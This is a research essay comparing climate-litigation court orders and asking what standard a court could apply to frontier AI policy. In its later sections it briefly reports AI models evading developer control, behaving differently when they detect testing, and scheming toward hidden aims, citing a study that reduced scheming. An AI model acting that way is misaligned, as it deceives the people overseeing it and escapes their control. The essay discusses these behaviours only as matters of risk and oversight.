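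De Jong and van Asselt also worry about whether the state will obey court orders. It was slow to act on *Urgenda*, and its response to rulings on nitrogen and aircraft noise has raised similar concerns. They fear a spiral in which disobedience leads judges to issue more intrusive orders, which anger politicians and make them less willing to obey. An order that lets the state choose its new target is an attempt to avoid this, but it depends on good faith, which the state has shown little of.

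### The appeal and the state's response so far

The cabinet in office in January left the decisions to its successor. On 10 April the new climate minister announced an appeal in the Dutch government's *Kabinetsaanpak Klimaatbeleid* (2026), a letter to parliament. The new cabinet had doubts about the legal framework the judges had used and the duties they had derived from UN conference decisions. It also objected to including international aviation and shipping, which specialised UN organisations regulate. It promised to carry out the judgment in the meantime, but asked the appeal court to suspend the emissions order. It did not ask the court to suspend the adaptation order.

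On 24 November 2026, the Hague Court of Appeal refused most of the state's request to pause the ruling. The state must go on preparing binding targets but may leave out international aviation and shipping (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Appeal court rejects state bid to pause Bonaire climate ruling*). According to Dagblad010's *Hof* (2026), the lower court should not have included these sectors in its order, because Greenpeace's lawyers had themselves expected national rules for them to be a problem and had made no demands about them. This also weakens one ground for suspecting that the Dutch target is below the UN benchmark, since the omission of these sectors was the main reason the judges gave for not comparing the two figures directly. The appeal itself was still pending when the government wrote to parliament about the ruling on 4 December.

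The government has been slow to prepare the law, but it has more to show than it did at the same stage of *Urgenda*. In July, a third of the way to the deadline, ministers told parliament that they were drafting a bill to amend the Climate Act, comparing options and planning a public consultation. They were less forthcoming about emissions. When members of parliament cited a consultancy's estimate that policy would miss the 2030 target by at least 6 megatonnes, the ministers referred to measures they might take in spring 2027, if necessary, to reach the 2040 target.

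A local panel on Bonaire has written a climate plan with residents' help and presented it to the island's executive. The government has published a draft national adaptation strategy that covers the Caribbean islands, and it expected to adopt the final version and a programme for carrying it out by the end of 2026. Funding is less certain, because the fund that pays for Dutch flood defences covers only the European Netherlands and no law yet allows the state to set flood safety standards for the islands. Van Veldhoven-van der Meer and Karremans named no amount when asked what budget would guarantee coastal protection by 2030.

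## How the orders compare in compliance and in demands on the court

The table below covers twelve rulings on climate policy. It counts the years from the filing of a case to the judgment that settled the order. It omits the French air-pollution case and the Dutch nitrogen case because they were not about greenhouse gas targets.

| Ruling | Form of order | Standard | Years to order | Time allowed | Compliance |
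|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland (Strasbourg), 2024 | Declaration | Human rights | 3.4 | No date | Not by March 2025 |
| Ireland, 2020 | Quashing | Framework law | About 3 | No date | New plan after 2.4 years |
| Britain, 2022 | Order to write a new report | Framework law | Under 1 | 8 months | On time, but the new report was unlawful too |
| New York, 2025 | Order to issue overdue regulations | Framework law | 0.6 | 3.5 months | No; the legislature changed the law |
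| Nepal, 2018 | Order to pass a climate law | Constitution | 1.3 | "As soon as possible" | Partly; no climate law by November 2025 |
| Germany, 2021 | Deadline order | Constitution | About 1 | 21 months | 18 months early |
| South Korea, 2024 | Deadline order | Constitution | 4.5 | 18 months | 6 months late |
| Netherlands (Bonaire), 2026 | Target-setting order | Human rights | 2.0, appeal pending | 18 months | Due July 2027 |
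| Netherlands (*Urgenda*), 2019 | Quantified order | Human rights | 6.1 | 5.5 years from the first judgment | On time, narrowly |
| Belgium, 2023 | Quantified order, penalty in reserve | Human rights and duty of care | 8.5, appeal pending | 7 years | Due 2030 |
| France (Grande-Synthe), 2021 | Quantified order with supervision | Framework law | 2.4 | 9 months | Court satisfied 3.6 years after the deadline |
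| France (Affaire du Siècle), 2021 | Quantified order | Carbon budget | 2.6 | 14 months | A few months late |

Seven of these orders had a deadline that has now passed. The Netherlands, Germany and Britain met theirs, South Korea complied late once and France twice, and New York never complied. The orders against Ireland, Nepal and Switzerland set no deadline. Ireland took nearly two and a half years to produce a new plan, and neither Nepal nor Switzerland had fully complied when observers last checked.

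The five cases decided under a framework law or carbon budget moved faster, each taking about three years or less, while cases based on human rights or a constitution took between one year and eight and a half. *Climate Constitutionalisation in Europe* (2025), which examines nineteen European cases, suggests one reason: judges rely less on international commitments when parliament has written them into a statute. But a statute did not make governments more likely to comply, as New York showed.

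The two slowest cases, *Urgenda* and the Belgian one, are also the two in which judges derived an emissions figure themselves, but much of the delay came from appeals and a procedural dispute. In *Urgenda*, the Hague court ordered a 25 per cent cut within 19 months, and the state's appeals took another four and a half years. The Belgian parties spent about three years disputing the language of the proceedings. The German, South Korean and Nepalese claimants could go straight to their country's top court, so no appeal was possible.

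Twelve rulings give little evidence of how often states comply. States met three of the seven expired orders on time. If those seven were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere between about 10 and 82 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. But the sample isn't random, because the table contains only cases that claimants won. Each form of order also appears at most four times, so nobody can separate the effect of a deadline order from the effect of national circumstances, such as an election year in Germany.

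### How often claimants win

Setzer and Higham, of the London School of Economics (LSE), show how selective such a table is in *Global Trends in Climate Change Litigation* (2026). They count at least 163 challenges, filed between 2015 and 2025, to the overall climate policy of a country or region. The highest court in the jurisdiction has decided 49 of them, 18 (37 per cent) with an outcome favourable to climate action and 31 with an unfavourable one.

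Claimants do better in narrower cases. Setzer and Higham found 215 climate cases of all kinds against governments that had reached a highest court, and more than half had favourable outcomes. Of these cases, 49 were broad challenges. Claimants won at least 90 of the other 166, or 54 per cent. Judges seem more willing to stop a project or correct a decision than to fault a whole policy, though weaker broad challenges may also be more likely to reach a highest court.

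Success also varies by region. Claimants do well in South and Southeast Asia, where many constitutions protect the environment, and badly in North America, where strict rules on standing keep many of them out of court. Many climate cases have reached Germany's highest courts, but few have succeeded, so the 2021 ruling is an exception even there.

The figures come mainly from a database at Columbia University, and they depend on judgements about what counts as one case and which outcomes are "favourable". LSE's *Global trends in climate litigation annexes* (2026) explains that several courts often hear proceedings about the same facts, so it is not always clear whether to count them as one case. Setzer and Higham's examples of success include the Indian power-line case, in which the court recognised a right to be free from the harmful effects of climate change but loosened its own earlier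 order.

More importantly, these are counts of court victories, not of their effects. Bookman and colleagues, writing for International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that studies democracy, cite an earlier LSE count in which 55 per cent of 549 decided cases outside the United States favoured climate action. They asked Higham, who had worked on the count, what the victories had achieved. She replied that some things were changing, but that "ascribing that to particular emissions reductions is quite hard".

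### Supervision, expert bodies and benchmarks

Lozada Gomez and Çalı come closer to measuring compliance. They list fifteen rulings by national courts and international bodies and describe what had happened to each by November 2025. In a rough grouping, states had done what was asked in three cases (Germany, Brazil and the Netherlands) and had complied partly or superficially in four. Six were pending or under review. India's court had changed its own order, and little was known about a Chilean ruling on retraining coal workers.

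One of the cases of partial compliance concerned islanders in the Torres Strait, off northern Australia. In 2022 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Australia had failed to protect them from rising seas. Australia refused to pay compensation but committed to some seawalls, which the islanders say it has not funded properly.

Sources disagree about compliance with *Urgenda*. International IDEA classes the order as implemented, while Lozada Gomez and Çalı add the criticism about emissions moving abroad.

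They recommend that courts supervise compliance, use expert bodies and set benchmarks in stages. They did not compare similar orders with and without these features, so the recommendation is informed advice more than a tested result.

The best evidence for supervision comes from France, where ministers had to keep returning to court with better figures. But supervision takes staff. Brazil's Supreme Court has a special centre for complex cases, which sets up "monitoring rooms" and develops indicators to check whether the government's measures are working. A court without such help has to rely on the parties and outside experts to interpret the figures.

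Expert bodies have a mixed record. Pakistan's court-appointed commission had to deal with separate ministries for water, agriculture, energy and the environment, each with its own budget and priorities. In Colombia, the Supreme Court ordered councils with young members to oversee the protection of the Amazon, but regional authorities lacked the expertise to monitor deforestation. France's High Council on Climate and Ireland's Advisory Council were more useful to judges. The state had set up both as permanent bodies, so their criticism was hard to dismiss as the claimants' opinion.

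The case for benchmarks rests mostly on reasoning rather than experience. An interim target would have exposed the Dutch government's inaction years before 2020, but none of the courts in the table wrote its own interim emissions figures into an order. The French judges used the government's existing yearly ceilings.

### Separating a ruling's effect from everything else

A state can comply with an order for reasons unrelated to the court, so a researcher measuring a ruling's effect has to estimate what would have happened without it.

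Elections are one reason that the dates of an order and of compliance can overstate a court's influence. In 2022 Brazil's Supreme Court ordered the government to reactivate a climate fund that it had left idle. The fund was running again 13 months later, but by then Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had replaced Jair Bolsonaro as president and was reviving environmental programmes generally. Lozada Gomez and Çalı cite the case as a sign that compliance may have to wait for a new government.

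Prices, weather and existing plans cause the same problem, as with the fall in Dutch emissions in 2020 and Germany's tighter targets of 2021.

The size of the extra cut that *Urgenda* required also depends on the starting point. Bookman and colleagues put it at 33 million tonnes, the difference between 198 million and the ceiling of 165 million. But they also report that the government was already planning a 17 per cent cut, which would have left about 183 million tonnes and made the extra cut only 18 million. Mayer estimates that the government's measures actually saved 1.3 million tonnes in 2020.

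Researchers also have to decide what to count as an effect. In a contribution to Setzer and Higham's report, Giuseppe Naglieri points out that one ruling can strengthen climate policy in one area and provoke a backlash in another. For example, after New Zealand's Supreme Court allowed a climate claim against several companies to proceed, the government announced a law to shield companies from climate liability.

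An event study is one of several research designs meant to get around these problems. It compares share prices in the days around a ruling with the prices expected from the rest of the market's movements. If coal shares drop by 3 per cent on the day of a judgment while the market stays flat, the judgment is a likely cause, because little else had time to change. Naglieri reports that Voeten (2025) found that claimants' victories against governments raised the share prices of renewable energy companies and lowered those of coal companies. This is good evidence that investors expect such rulings to matter, but it cannot show whether they are right.

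Process tracing follows the steps between a ruling and a result. A researcher might look for a ministry memo that cites the judgment, then a draft bill that follows the memo, then a vote. The Climpact project at the University of Bari is applying it, together with legal and economic analysis, to around 500 cases. Process tracing can reveal a court's influence even when emissions figures are too noisy to show it, but it often relies on accounts from people with a stake in the answer. For example, Setzer and Higham report that South Korea's 2035 pledge would probably have been weaker without the 2024 ruling. Their source, Youn Sejong, may well be right, but he was a lawyer for the young claimants.

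A simpler method is to count references to a ruling. According to a 2022 study cited by Bookman and colleagues, more than 1,200 documents from the Dutch lower house mention *Urgenda*. This shows that politicians paid attention to the ruling, though they may also mention it to complain about it. Naglieri concludes that the field cannot yet say with confidence when climate litigation changes policy. He thinks finding out will take a combination of these methods.

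### Precise orders and open ones

The cases suggest that a precise order is easier to check than an open one but harder to justify, because the court needs a number it can defend. An open order is harder to enforce because the parties can keep arguing about whether the state has done enough. A University of Oxford summary of Lozada Gomez and Çalı's work describes a similar tension between abstract declarations, which rarely lead to action, and very detailed orders, which risk overreach.

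*Urgenda* and the South Korean case fit this pattern. The official inventory settled whether the Netherlands had met its target, but the judges had needed years of climate conference decisions to justify the figure. The South Korean court avoided choosing a figure, and the adequacy of the resulting law is still disputed. Eco-Business' *South Korea takes first legislative step toward binding post-2030 climate goals* describes an earlier version of the bill that would have required yearly and sector-by-sector pathways up to 2050. The court's order left room for both that version and the looser ranges that the Assembly adopted.

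The Dutch case against Shell shows that an order for a specific emissions cut can be overturned if the number lacks enough support. A lower court had ordered the 45 per cent cut that Milieudefensie wanted. The appeal judges overturned that order but still thought that Shell had a duty to act on climate change. LSE's *Submission to UN Special Rapporteur consultation on the role of justice systems* (2026) suggests that such orders are hard to win partly because judges lack confidence with complex scientific evidence.

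Other cases fit this pattern less well. The German parliament obeyed its order within weeks, even though the order left the level of the targets open. The New York order was about as clear as an order can be but produced no regulations. In both cases, political will mattered more than precision. In France, the target was precise and also easy to justify, because parliament had chosen it. The trade-off largely disappears when a court can take the target from the defendant's own law.

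Precision can also make an order worse. India's Supreme Court first restricted power lines across about 99,000 square kilometres of bustard habitat. Anyone could check compliance with this order, but it was too broad. Three years later the court reduced the area where lines had to go underground to about 13,000 square kilometres, and asked a committee of seven experts to decide where burying them was feasible. Colombia's consultations on the Amazon were also easy to verify, but they were no substitute for measures against deforestation.

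An order can be easy to check even if it sets no number. In *Finch* (2024), the UK Supreme Court ruled that a council should have assessed the emissions from burning a well's oil before it approved drilling in Surrey. Drilling stopped, and by June 2026 the developer had not submitted the new assessment it had promised. The developer could not go ahead without a valid permit, so the judges did not have to decide how much oil Britain may burn. This works for a single project, but when a national policy is weak, there is usually no permit for a court to cancel.

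The numbers behind an order can also go out of date. Setzer and Higham cite recent estimates that the world will use up its remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C within a few years. A court that repeated the Belgian calculation after that would have no budget left to divide. Claimants are already arguing instead that rich countries must cut emissions as fast as they can at home and make up the shortfall by paying for cuts abroad. That may be fair, but it requires a court to judge how fast a country can feasibly cut emissions, which is harder than calculating its share of a budget.

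The forms of order also differ in when the court has to do its work. The Dutch judges did nearly all of their work before the order, because they had to justify the figure through three rounds of litigation. The French judges already had a figure and did most of their work afterwards, reviewing forecasts and new policies until 2025. The German court avoided both tasks in 2021, but campaigners have now returned to ask it whether the current policy is good enough.

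## What standard a court could apply to frontier AI policy

The courts that found climate policies too weak measured them against an existing standard. The Dutch judges used a range of emissions cuts from the IPCC that governments had repeated for years, and the Irish, French and New York judges used statutes. A court asked to rule on frontier AI in December 2026 would find several documents that look similar, but most impose duties on the companies that build the models, and few impose duties on states.

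| Benchmark | Whom it binds | Figures in it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers; the European Commission must keep a threshold current | 10^25 training operations |
| EU code of practice | Nobody by law; developers can sign it | No risk limit; developers set their own |
| California's SB 53 | Developers; some state agencies must report | 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage; 10^26 operations |
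| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers; a minister must write a plan | 10^26 operations, set by decree |
| International AI Safety Report | Nobody | No limit |
| Companies' safety frameworks | The company itself, with legal force in California | Mostly capability thresholds |
| White House accord | Nobody by law | Dates, but no level of safety |

### The European Union's rules for developers

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The definition, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* reproduces, covers risks that are specific to highly capable models and can spread widely, including foreseeable harm to public health or safety. It does not specify how likely or how severe the harm must be. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

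Developers of these models must assess and reduce risks including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained powers to enforce these duties. It can demand information or access to a model, require safety measures, fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or have the model withdrawn. The Commission describes technical talks with developers as its first tool. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

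The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one voluntary way to comply, but states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Under the code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reprints, a developer divides each main risk into tiers according to what a model can do. It must include at least one tier that its model has not reached, explain why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin. It may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Its estimate of the risk does not have to be a number, and the code gives "moderate" as one example.

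CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They have to set their criteria in advance, which makes it harder to relax them just before a release, but they can amend their frameworks later if they record the change and the reason.

A court could use all this to judge a developer, but it would learn little from it about what the Netherlands or Belgium owes its residents. A government could argue that it has left regulation of the most capable models to the EU. The Belgian judges rejected a similar argument about climate, but it would be harder to reject for AI because EU climate law allows stricter national targets, whereas the AI Act generally prevents member states from adding their own restrictions.

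The Act does require the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*. This is a duty to keep a definition up to date, and the Commission judges when an update is needed.

### California and South Korea: some duties on the state

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, comes closest to defining an AI catastrophe numerically. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an unofficial copy of the law). The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without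 meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

The law sets only half of a risk limit, because it specifies how bad the incident must be but its only guide to probability is the word "material". A judge could not tell from the definition whether a chance of one in a thousand counts.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, but they choose its thresholds. The law therefore makes a company's own promises legally binding, though the company can change them if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. The promises are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 7 per cent for setting a risk tolerance because the developer had not expressly stated in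 its framework how much risk it would accept.

SB 53 also gives some tasks to the state. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing yearly summaries of safety incidents. A court could enforce these dates much as the New York judge enforced the deadline for climate regulations. But the department could comply by submitting a report that recommends no changes, which would not make Californians any safer.

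New York and Illinois have also passed laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California has no substantive standard that a model must meet before release (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). But on 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight and a power to shut models down in an emergency. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the plan would also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The state's attorney general and a state senator have introduced a bill with "speed limits" for AI, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). If the legislature enacted baseline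 standards and told an agency to apply them, a court could hold the agency to that statute.

South Korea already has something closer to a framework law. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires the science minister to draw up a national AI plan every three years. It also requires developers above a computing threshold to identify and reduce risks. A Korean claimant could ask a court to compare the plan with the Act, as the Irish campaigners did with their climate plan. But the Irish statute set a goal for 2050, whereas the Korean Act sets no level of safety for the plan to reach, and it covers industrial policy, skills and investment as well as safety. A minister could probably satisfy it with a plan that is mostly about data centres and deals only briefly with dangerous models.

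### Evidence and promises that bind nobody

The nearest counterpart to the IPCC's work is the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Some thirty countries nominate advisers, but the writers have the final say. Governments approve IPCC summaries line by line, so it is more awkward for a state to dispute those summaries in court than it would be to dispute the AI report.

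The report could still help a claimant prove that the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a danger, which is part of the test under Article 2 of the European Convention. It would not help a court decide what the authorities should have done, because it makes no policy recommendations and has nothing like the IPCC table that set out a range of emissions cuts for developed countries.

The AI summits have produced one parallel to the climate conferences that endorsed that range. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU said they would work on shared thresholds for severe risks from frontier AI. Their statement is about as weak as the Bali footnote of 2007, and governments have yet to agree on an AI threshold that later summits could repeat.

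The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is more specific. President Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the government's new AI task force also told the companies in October to report rogue behaviour by their models.

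The accord had no dates at first, but the companies agreed on some in December:

| Date | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

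These promises remain voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Trump called the accord morally binding. Anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, but the accord does not define what counts as safe.

A claimant might use the accord as evidence of what the government itself considered necessary. If the federal government later stopped asking for external audits, a court could ask why, as the Dutch courts did when the state abandoned its target. But the court would first have to find that the federal government has a legal duty to protect people from AI, which looks unlikely after *Juliana*.

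### Why AI has no tonne of carbon

Anyone can add up tonnes of carbon dioxide and compare the totals between countries, but AI safety has no such unit and no accepted way to add different dangers together. One model might make fraud easier, another might help a trained biologist cause harm, and a third might work around its developer's controls.

Frontier AI policy also has no budget to divide, unlike in the Belgian and Korean cases. If ten countries supervise their AI developers well and one does not, that one country can cause the whole disaster, and the others cannot make up for it by being 10 per cent more careful. Most countries are exposed to every frontier model but host no frontier developer, so a court there would have no national quantity to order the state to reduce.

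Many developers consider only marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to some baseline, and so avoid measuring total risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they choose different baselines, such as human performance. If the baseline is what competitors have already released, risk can rise without any company seeming responsible. Suppose five companies in turn each release a model 10 per cent riskier than the last. The fifth model is then 61 per cent riskier than the one they started from. The Dutch state's defence that its emissions were a "drop in the ocean" had the same flaw, and the courts could reject it because they could add up emissions from different countries.

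Computing power is the most popular substitute for a unit of risk. Regulators can count the calculations used in training, and developers can estimate them before training starts. Models trained with more computing power have also generally been more capable. This measure may be good enough for deciding which companies should report to a regulator.

The number of calculations used to train a model is a poor measure of its danger. A developer can make a trained model much safer by adding safeguards, or more dangerous by releasing it without them, with little change to that number. After training, a model can also become more capable if it is given more computing time to work on a problem.

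Which models a computing threshold covers also changes over time. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in four years with about 6 × 10^24, which is below both the Californian and the European threshold. Cheaper chips have the opposite effect, because they bring more models above the threshold. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code assumed that the systemic-risk rules would apply to 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. A court that ordered a state to keep training below a fixed amount of computing could therefore restrict harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

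### Limits borrowed from nuclear power and aviation

Other industries do have numerical limits, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites two. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, that is about one in 330,000 a year. British nuclear regulators regard a yearly risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those limits, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

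Several researchers want something similar for AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends that companies state the most risk they will accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) more cautiously proposes that companies use risk limits mainly to work out which capabilities should trigger precautions, and then base their decisions on those capabilities, because risk estimates are too unreliable. It also argues that regulators are ultimately better placed than companies to set the limits.

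That division seems sensible for a company, but it is awkward for a court. A capability threshold such as "can guide a novice through making a biological weapon" is easier to test than a probability, but someone still has to decide how strong the safeguards must be once a model crosses the threshold.

A risk limit also needs a unit, such as the flight-hour in aviation or the plant-year in nuclear power. The choice of unit makes a big difference. If a model gives a billion answers a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion answers would allow one catastrophe a day.

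### One in 10,000 a year: a worked example

A court, or a regulator acting on its order, could combine the British nuclear limit with California's definition of a catastrophe. A developer would then have to show that the chance of its model contributing to an incident with more than 50 deaths is below one in 10,000 a year. The British figure applies to one person's risk of death, so someone would have to justify using it for mass-casualty incidents.

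Experience alone cannot show that a frontier model's yearly risk of catastrophe is below one in 10,000. After a given number of years without a catastrophe, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that the yearly risk is below about three divided by that number. A developer would therefore need about 30,000 years of operation without a catastrophe to meet that threshold. Twenty similar models that each ran for a year without one would only rule out a yearly risk above about 15 per cent, and developers replace their models long before the record gets much longer.

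Nuclear engineers also have few accidents to study, so they break an accident into steps. If a plant loses outside power once in ten years, and each of two independent backup generators fails to start one time in a hundred, all power fails about once in 100,000 years. Engineers can estimate how often generators fail by testing them and keeping records. A developer could try this method for one route to disaster, an attack with a biological or chemical weapon. The figures below are invented.

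| Step | Assumed figure | Evidence the developer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year to misuse the model | 10 | Intelligence about attackers, much of it secret |
| Attempts in which the model's help would be decisive | 1 in 10 | Trials of people working with and without the model |
| Attempts that get past the safeguards | 1 in 100 | Tests by people as skilled and patient as real attackers |
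| Attacks that then kill more than 50 people | 1 in 10 | Past attacks, of which there are few |

Multiplying the steps gives one catastrophe in 1,000 years, ten times the limit. The developer could meet the limit by improving its safeguards until they fail only one time in 1,000. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, it would need about 3,000 realistic tests without a failure.

That can be done, but the result would not mean much. Attackers keep trying after a refusal, and if each try has a 1 per cent chance of getting through, someone who makes 100 independent tries has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The other figures are even less certain. If each of the four could be three times too high or too low, the original answer could lie anywhere from one in 12 a year, which is far above the limit, to one in 81,000, which is comfortably below it.

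The calculation also covers only one danger. For loss of control there is no list of parts with known failure rates, and a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is in a test. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which examines how developers could build a structured case that a model is safe, cites a training method tested by OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research. They reported that it reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. This is good evidence that the method helped in the tests, but nobody knows how to convert a rate of misbehaviour in test scenarios into a yearly chance of 50 deaths.

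### How far the estimates differ

A court could ask experts for a judgement instead of a calculation. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, did this in a 2022 tournament of specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The yearly figures here assume the same risk every year.

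| Group | Question | Median answer | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists, 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | 1 in 2,600 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 1 in 20,500 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 5% | 1 in 1,950 |

Extinction would kill everyone, so the first two yearly figures are also each person's yearly risk of dying that way. A judge could compare them directly with the British limit of one in 10,000. The specialists' median is about four times the limit, and the superforecasters' is half of it. The two groups debated for months, but their estimates hardly moved closer together. A court would have to decide which group to believe before it could say whether the limit had been exceeded.

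The answers also depend on the wording. The 2023 survey asked some researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by a failure to control AI. That is a narrower event than AI causing it in any way, so it should be less likely, but their median answer was higher, at 10 per cent. Both exercises also predate today's models.

In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, biosecurity experts put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The extra 1.2 percentage points are 120 times the limit in the worked example. But spread over eight billion people, 100,000 deaths at that probability add only about one in seven million to each person's yearly risk of death, which British nuclear regulators would call broadly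 acceptable. The regulators have a separate, much stricter limit for accidents that kill 100 people or more. A court could therefore use the same estimate to reject or uphold a policy, depending on which nuclear limit it borrowed.

No court could responsibly derive a figure for AI from estimates like these.

### Judging the state's reasons instead

A court may be able to judge frontier AI policy without a numerical standard, by asking whether the state assessed the danger, used that assessment to choose its policy and can explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. In the Bonaire case, the Hague court found a climate target inadequate largely because the state had not justified it. The European Court of Human Rights did not calculate the probability of a mudslide before ruling against Russia for neglecting a damaged dam.

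Even nuclear law does not depend entirely on numerical limits. In 1978 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reviewed the Atomic Energy Act in a dispute over a reactor at Kalkar. The Act set no maximum probability for an accident and required precautions that reflected the state of science and technology. The judges accepted this open wording because a fixed rule would soon fall behind the research. They held that people have to live with a residual risk that practical reason cannot exclude. But they held that the authorities must refuse the licence if scientists consider a precaution necessary and engineers cannot yet provide it.

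The EU code has a similar phrase but is more lenient, since the minimum it sets is often the best current methods. If nobody's methods work well, a developer can follow the best practice in the industry and still release a dangerous model. A judge who applied the Kalkar test to frontier AI would have to decide whether even the best current methods are good enough. That would be demanding and would probably bring back the charge that judges are making policy.

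Short of that, a court could borrow the questions that developers must answer under the code. Developers must explain why a model's risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. They must also estimate when they will have a model that reaches the next risk tier. A court could reasonably require a government to answer the same questions about the country as a whole, including which dangers it has examined, who checked the work and what it would do if a model crossed a dangerous threshold next year. None of this requires a probability, and the German climate ruling of 2021 shows that judges can require a state to prepare for a danger of uncertain size.

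A serious weakness of this approach is that experts disagree so much about AI that almost any government can find a respectable one who supports its policy. A minister could cite the superforecasters, describe the safeguards that companies have promised, and conclude that no new rules are necessary. The conclusion might be wrong, but a judge who reviews only the reasoning would struggle to fault it. In the Bonaire case, figures such as Dutch emissions per person still made the state's silence look suspicious. Most of Strasbourg's list for climate policies also depends on a quantity that states can budget and count down to zero.

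The evidence is also harder to get. Developers send their risk reports to the AI Office under confidentiality rules, and SB 53 exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from California's public records law. A claimant may therefore be unable to show that the government's assessment is wrong. The government may not have seen the evidence either, which can help the claimant, because a state that never asked for the evidence cannot easily say that it weighed the risk.

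Reviewing the state's reasons is therefore a workable standard when a government has made no serious assessment, or has ignored the one it made. A court applying it would find gaps such as the lack of any authority with access to the models. A challenge would rarely succeed against a government that has studied the problem carefully and chosen to do little, unless the court heard experts of its own and was willing to say that the state's reasons were bad.

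## Each form of order applied to frontier AI

By early December 2026 there was no known lawsuit to make a state regulate frontier AI, and no known scholarship on what a court should order in one. Legal scholars have started with whether states have a duty to regulate at all. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that they do, because AI might cause human extinction and the right to life obliges states to address threats to life. Their argument depends on the precautionary principle, under which a state should act against a grave danger before the evidence is complete. They focus on states because human rights law is hard to apply directly to private companies.

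The closest case against a state comes from India and concerns the government's own use of AI. Narendra Kumar Goswami, an advocate, asked the Supreme Court for binding guidelines on "high-risk" systems in welfare, policing and surveillance. He complained that no comprehensive statute covered them (Free Press Journal, *Supreme Court asks Centre to consider plea flagging high risk AI*). At the hearing on 13 August 2026, he pressed for an order requiring the government to disclose all such systems. The judges replied that the issue was "highly technical" and "in policy domain" (Deccan Chronicle, *SC Pushes Authorities to Shape Clear AI Ethics Guidelines*). In their order, they expressed no opinion and told the authorities to "consider the representation", according to LiveLaw's summary (2026).

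An earlier Indian petition for rules on the misuse of AI ended in December 2025 because the government had already published draft rules for consultation, as Bawa (2025) reported in *'Govt Already Addressing Misuse Of AI-Generated Content'*. The case ended even though the draft rules did not yet protect anyone.

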